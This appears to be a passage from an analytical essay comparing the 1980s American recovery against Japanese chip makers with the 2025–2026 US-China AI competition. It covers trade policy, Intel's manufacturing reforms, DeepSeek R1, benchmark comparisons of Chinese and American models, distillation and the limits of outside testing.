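To settle the cases, the two governments reached the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in the summer of 1986. The Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese firm's DRAMs and EPROMs, and MITI monitored prices and production. A secret side letter set a target for foreign chips to reach 20 percent of the Japanese market. In 1987 the Reagan administration briefly imposed retaliatory tariffs in a dispute over Japanese prices in other countries. A second agreement, in force from 1991 to 1996, weakened the price controls, which had hurt American computer makers.

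The agreement came too late to save most American DRAM production. DRAM prices stopped falling in 1986 and climbed to a peak in 1988–89, which mainly benefited the Japanese firms that still made DRAMs. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated their extra profits at $3 billion to $4 billion. The American industry group blamed collusion organised by MITI before the agreement. American critics had long complained about MITI's power to coordinate Japanese firms, yet the agreement gave it a formal way to police prices and output.

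The other main response was Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American companies, including HP, founded in 1987. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, and the members together contributed the same amount. The members were reluctant to share manufacturing secrets and could not agree on a research programme, so Sematech turned to helping the American firms that made chip-making equipment. Its spending on projects with these firms rose from $30 million in 1989 to $130 million in 1991.

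### How Intel rebuilt its manufacturing

In January 1985 Moore and Grove put Craig Barrett, a former Stanford materials scientist, in charge of Intel's chip factories. They told him to halve manufacturing costs that year and again the next. Barrett closed eight factories and laid off nearly 5,000 people, more than a fifth of the workforce.

He also took his factory managers to Japan and told them to copy what they saw. Intel engineers spent long periods at Oki and Sanyo, which were making some of Intel's older chips under contract. When they returned, they cleaned up the production lines and automated manual work. Intel trained all its production engineers and technicians in statistical process control, the kind of method Deming and Juran had taught in Japan thirty years before. Equipment suppliers took over maintaining their own machines, and Intel paid them a bonus if the machines kept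 running and a lower fee if they did not.

Intel made one of the most important changes. Under a policy it called "copy exactly", its engineers perfected each new process in a pilot factory, and every production plant had to copy it down to the length of the pipe connections. No plant could alter the process without approval from a central committee, and some engineers resigned over it. But a new plant could now match the pilot factory's yield almost at once, which had previously taken two years.

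According to Lécuyer, Intel's yields rose from about 50 percent in 1985 to more than 80 percent in 1992, and the share of time its machines were running rose from 20 percent to 60 percent. Sales per employee more than tripled between 1984 and 1992, partly because Intel could charge high prices for its microprocessors. By 1992 Intel was the largest semiconductor company in the world.

### Why the American industry recovered

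The American semiconductor industry held 59 percent of the world market in 1978, and Japan's held 28 percent. In 1989 the American industry trailed Japan's, 43 percent to 48, but by 1992 it had regained a slight lead. It did not win back the DRAM market, so the recovery must have come mainly from other products.

Langlois and Steinmueller give most weight to microprocessors and other chips whose value lies in their design. As personal computers spread, microprocessors and related chips grew from 17 percent of the open chip market in 1988 to 26 percent in 1994. American firms made about two-thirds of them. Leaving DRAMs had pushed Intel and others to concentrate on these chips. High memory prices, meanwhile, kept Japanese firms invested in a business that soon became much less profitable. The yen also nearly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and late 1992, which made Japanese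 exports more expensive.

This explanation largely fits with Lécuyer's. Demand for microprocessors would have existed without Barrett's reforms, but Intel might not have kept the business to itself. Chip makers normally licensed a second company to make each microprocessor, so that customers had another source. Intel refused to do this with its 386, introduced in October 1985, and it needed reliable factories to persuade customers to accept a single supplier. Intel had also sued NEC over the copying of its microprocessor software, and the lawsuit put American buyers off NEC's chips.

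Trade policy probably helped Intel survive, since the dumping case led Japanese firms to raise their EPROM prices. Some industry officials claimed that EPROM profits under the agreement paid for Intel's microprocessors. Those profits can't have paid for the 386, which was on sale before the agreement, and Lécuyer describes Intel's EPROM business as barely profitable at the end of 1986. Higher EPROM prices later in the decade may have helped pay for the 386's successors.

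Sematech is harder to judge. Its members were generally pleased with it, but the recovery had begun before it produced many results. In his 2024 review of *Chip War*, Flamm credits Sematech with later helping the industry shorten the gap between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. He dates the resulting acceleration to after 1994, so it could explain why American firms pulled further ahead in the late 1990s, but not how they drew level in 1992.

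Flamm criticises Miller for leaving this out. Miller covers the founding of Sematech, but Flamm says he ends its story in 1990, with the death of its first chief executive, Robert Noyce, and says little about the effects of trade policy. Flamm also objects that Miller "implausibly credits" the American resurgence of the 1990s to Micron's entry into memory chips. Other kinds of chip accounted for most of the growth in American sales that decade. The sales figures support Flamm. Micron sold about $2.5 billion of DRAMs in 1995, making it only the eighth-largest producer, while Intel had sold $9.85 billion of chips the year before.

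Micron matters more to the later collapse of the Japanese DRAM business. Japanese firms held more than 70 percent of the world market until around 1990 but only about 10 percent by 2008, according to *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008). Korean competition caused much of this decline. Samsung and its Korean rivals had kept investing through the slump of 1985, and by 1993 Samsung was the world's largest maker of memory chips. Micron competed by shrinking its chips to get more from each wafer. By 1996 NEC had reduced its 16-megabit DRAM to 71 percent of its 1991 size, while Micron had one that was only 28 percent of that size.

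Japanese companies made mistakes of their own. Chuma and Hashimoto show that these companies were still presenting some of the most advanced DRAM research in the 1990s, but were slower than Samsung to bring new chips to market and slower than Micron to make existing ones cheaply. They blame company organisations that could not cope with increasingly complex products and factories. Everett Ehrlich, a former chief economist of the computer maker Unisys, emphasises overinvestment more. In The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002), he argues that each generation of chips required new factories costing billions of dollars, which firms then had to keep busy at almost any price. In his view, cheap Japanese memory mainly helped American computer and software companies.

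Fujitsu left the commodity DRAM business in 1998, Toshiba in 2001 and Mitsubishi in 2002. But Ehrlich exaggerates when he writes that no new Japanese memory chips were left by 2002. Hitachi and NEC had combined their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form Elpida, which was still making DRAM in 2008.

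## The episode as a precedent for learning that an AI rival is ahead

Many American chip makers judged their Japanese rivals by reputation, and learned from HP, which bought chips from both countries, that they had fallen behind on reliability. If AI works the same way, a company or country that thinks it leads could fall behind on something it doesn't measure, and first hear of it from a customer or tester that uses both sides' models.

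Writers on AI don't seem to have used Anderson's talk as a precedent, though they know the wider history. Frey's *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) compares the fear in Washington that China will leap ahead in AI and robotics with the fear of Japan there in the 1980s. At that time, *Japan as Number One* was a best-seller and American firms had given up on DRAMs. The closest parallel in AI to Anderson's talk came in January 2025.

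### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), few people in the West outside the field had heard of the company, which was just over 18 months old. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss in American technology shares at $1 trillion.

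In a recorded conversation between two fellows of Stanford's Hoover Institution (Economy and Zegart, 2025), Amy Zegart said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised investors and the CIA, but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed the company for a couple of years. Elizabeth Economy had found people from American AI companies equally unsurprised. Much the same happened in 1980, when Anderson's figures shocked his audience two years after Robert Noyce had brought similar news back to Intel.

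Much of the evidence was public. After R1 came out, Zegart and a research assistant looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five papers and found good information on 201. More than half had never trained outside China, which suggested that the country could produce strong AI researchers without American universities. An analyst could have done much of this work before the release.

HP found that Japanese chips were better than American ones on the measure it reported, whereas Zegart says that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best model, with less money and computing power. Americans learned from R1 that a rival was closer, and could work more cheaply, than they had thought. Some commentators called this a "Sputnik moment", but the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States when it put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit in 1957.

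Zegart called the R1 episode a "near miss". She worries about "strategic technical surprise", in which China gains an advantage from a new technology before the US government sees it coming, and the United States then can't catch up. R1 did not give China such an advantage, but the government's surprise suggests it might have missed a model that did.

### How large the American lead is

Several organisations have since measured the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) gives the estimate from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes its own index, and its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that leading Chinese model's score in October 2026.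 Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports the same firm's later ranking.

| Date | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| April 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | Best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one |
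| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, older index | Kimi K3.1 Pro in 4th place, with 55 points |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, revised index | Kimi K3.1 Pro in 12th place, with 47 points; the leader has 65 |

The two results from April 2026 sound very different but are not necessarily in conflict, because a small percentage can represent months of work. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, whose parameters the developers keep private. Eight points is about 5 percent of the 154 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in late 2025, but it corresponded to a lag of four months. The same gap can look trivial or alarming depending on which figure someone quotes, as with the ratios that writers took from HP's table.

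In July 2026 many people thought the gap had closed. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is building the parts of websites that users see. It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship on text and cost 40 percent less.

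According to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Unlike the chip makers of the 1970s, who relied on reputation, they were relying on measurements. But CAISI's figure of eight months was for a DeepSeek model, and K3 came from a different company. Gul describes the Chinese industry as a rotating cast of dozens of developers, so testing the best-known one can't show what another is about to release.

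Reports that China was catching up continued into the autumn. In mid-September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3's successor had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

Then, at the end of October, Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions. By early December no Chinese model was in the top ten. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the revision was reasonable because it now matters most whether a model can finish complex work by itself, and the older tests partly hid differences in that ability. The revision probably doesn't explain the whole fall. OpenAI's entry in the December ranking was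 a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so Kimi also faced stronger competition. Kimi's scores of 55 and 47 come from different sets of tests, so we can't tell from them whether it got better or worse.

The American lead at the end of 2026 therefore looks substantial, though its size depends on the test. HP's result was better supported than Kimi's fourth place, because other buyers also found that Japanese 16K chips failed less often.

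### How quickly buyers can test a model

HP took about three years to work out that the Japanese chips were better. Outsiders can test an AI model much faster. Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Kimi K3 one day after its release, including what it cost to run on each task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes, came out within a week of the release, before Moonshot was due to publish the model's parameters. If a rival's released model were clearly better, its competitors would probably know within days.

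Such early tests are more like HP's incoming inspection than its records of failures in customers' machines. They show what a model can do when it is new, but reveal less about how it holds up over months of ordinary work. A benchmark score can also hide how often a model succeeds when it repeats the same task. One of the institutes' tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven.

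If the institutes had counted any success in ten tries as a pass, all three models would have passed. But someone who needed the job done on the first try would see a large difference between them. Ten attempts are too few to give precise success rates, but Kimi K3 also made less progress on average, reaching step 17 while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

The institutes also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the V8 engine, part of Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it in 20 of them on average. One week after K3's success at web coding made news, there was good evidence that it was well behind in another field. However, the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full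 ability, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results.

It also matters who does the testing, as it did when the Japanese industry hosted Anderson's talk. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be right, since the models and tests were different. But CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so a buyer would be wise to check its conclusions against those of testers elsewhere.

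Companies that use models from both countries are in a position closer to HP's. In congressional testimony, Chan (2026) cites Brian Chesky, the head of the rental company Airbnb, who said its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. Chesky called Qwen fast, capable and inexpensive. His statement is evidence that a large American company finds a Chinese model good enough, but it doesn't compare failure rates, as Anderson did.

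### Models that outsiders can't test

A company can also keep its best model to itself. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147 and R1 scores 139. So OpenAI probably already had a better model when R1 alarmed investors, though the version of o3 it released in April may have differed from the one it announced. When Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were also already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which buyers could not yet compare with K3.

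HP faced a version of this problem in 1980 because it could not buy the memory chips that IBM made for itself. But IBM put those chips into computers that it sold or leased, so customers would notice if the machines broke down. An AI developer could keep a model unreleased and use it only for its own research, and outsiders might then have no product to examine. They would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much computing power the developer was using or whether its researchers had stopped publishing. Zegart could study DeepSeek's staff because the company published papers that named them. She says American companies now tell their employees not to talk about their work.

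Secrecy can also make people believe in a lead that doesn't exist. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to support research on an atomic bomb, fearing that Germany would build one first. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, but the American project continued until it produced a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

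The same thing happened after Sputnik. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, and the government hurried to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had about forty such missiles, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later called the fear an illusion.

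Anderson's evidence was much better than that, since HP had chips from both countries in its factory. A claim that a rival has a superior secret model would be more like the missile estimates. Acting on such a claim could do harm if it were wrong, because a government that thinks it is losing may press its companies to move faster and take less care. R1 changed Zegart's view in this direction. She had leaned towards pausing and protecting the technology, but now considers that misguided and wants the United States to race ahead and set the standards.

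### How easily a rival can copy a lead

American chip makers could visit Japanese factories and still need years to match them. In *Chip War*, Miller describes how the Soviet Union stole chips and hundreds of chip-making machines but stayed five to ten years behind. AI may be easier to copy because a model's parameters are a computer file, which a thief can take or an open-weight developer can give away. Zegart adds that much of the knowledge is in researchers' heads, and that Americans were soon studying DeepSeek's model.

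Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting the file. In distillation, they collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model on them. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Chan argued in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published innovations of their own.

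Events in November suggest that it matters a good deal. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A new American rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects that if it lost this access entirely, its major releases would come a year or more apart instead of six months. These details come from unnamed sources, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, but The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same two pressures.

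Easy copying partly helps a leader that has been overtaken. If the rival's model is open-weight, the former leader can download it and learn from it the same day. Catching up would take longer if the rival kept its model closed and blocked distillation, as American companies now try to do.

### Whether the lead would decide the contest

Japan's lead in DRAMs did not stop the American chip industry from recovering in the 1990s. The title of Frey's article, *How America outcompeted Japan*, makes the same point about the two economies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a more general reason to expect this in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), where he argues that countries rise more by spreading a technology across many industries than by inventing it first. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were more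 scientifically advanced than the United States and made very sophisticated machine tools. But American manufacturers adopted the tools more widely, helped by new universities that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

Ding doesn't discuss memory chips in the interview, but they fit his argument, since American companies could put cheap Japanese DRAMs into their computers. But his argument isn't entirely reassuring for the United States. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that China's government cares more about using AI throughout the economy than about building the most advanced system. A country that watched only benchmark scores could miss a Chinese lead in adoption, much as American chip makers paid too little attention to reliability.

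Ding also thought that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, which would leave plenty of time to respond. He was speaking in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and that estimate now looks too long. Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, is becoming an important reason for the American lead. If so, a small lead could grow. Experience gave the leading DRAM makers a similar advantage, and the Japanese firms still lost their lead, but DRAM makers could not use their factories to design better ones in the way that AI developers may use AI to build better AI.

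The Japanese chip makers had a financial advantage over their American rivals, but in AI the American companies have the advantage. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. The average for the four American companies is roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly average. An American AI developer that found itself behind would be better able to pay for a recovery than Intel was in 1985.

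### What a warning can achieve

The reason to take the HP episode seriously is that a warning gives the leader a chance to act. HP's American suppliers closed most of the measured gap in reliability within a year. House, however, writes that most American chip vendors ignored Anderson's warning for another five years. His account is too harsh about reliability, but it fits Intel, which did not overhaul its factories until 1985.

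An AI company could likewise raise its score on a benchmark it had just lost on without fixing the underlying weakness. After R1, Zegart recommended changes that would take much longer to affect any ranking, including more federal money for basic research and stronger recruitment of foreign researchers. The better American scores in late 2026 don't show that the country has made those changes. New American models contributed to the scores, but the obstacles that slowed Chinese developers probably did too, and those obstacles don't improve American research.
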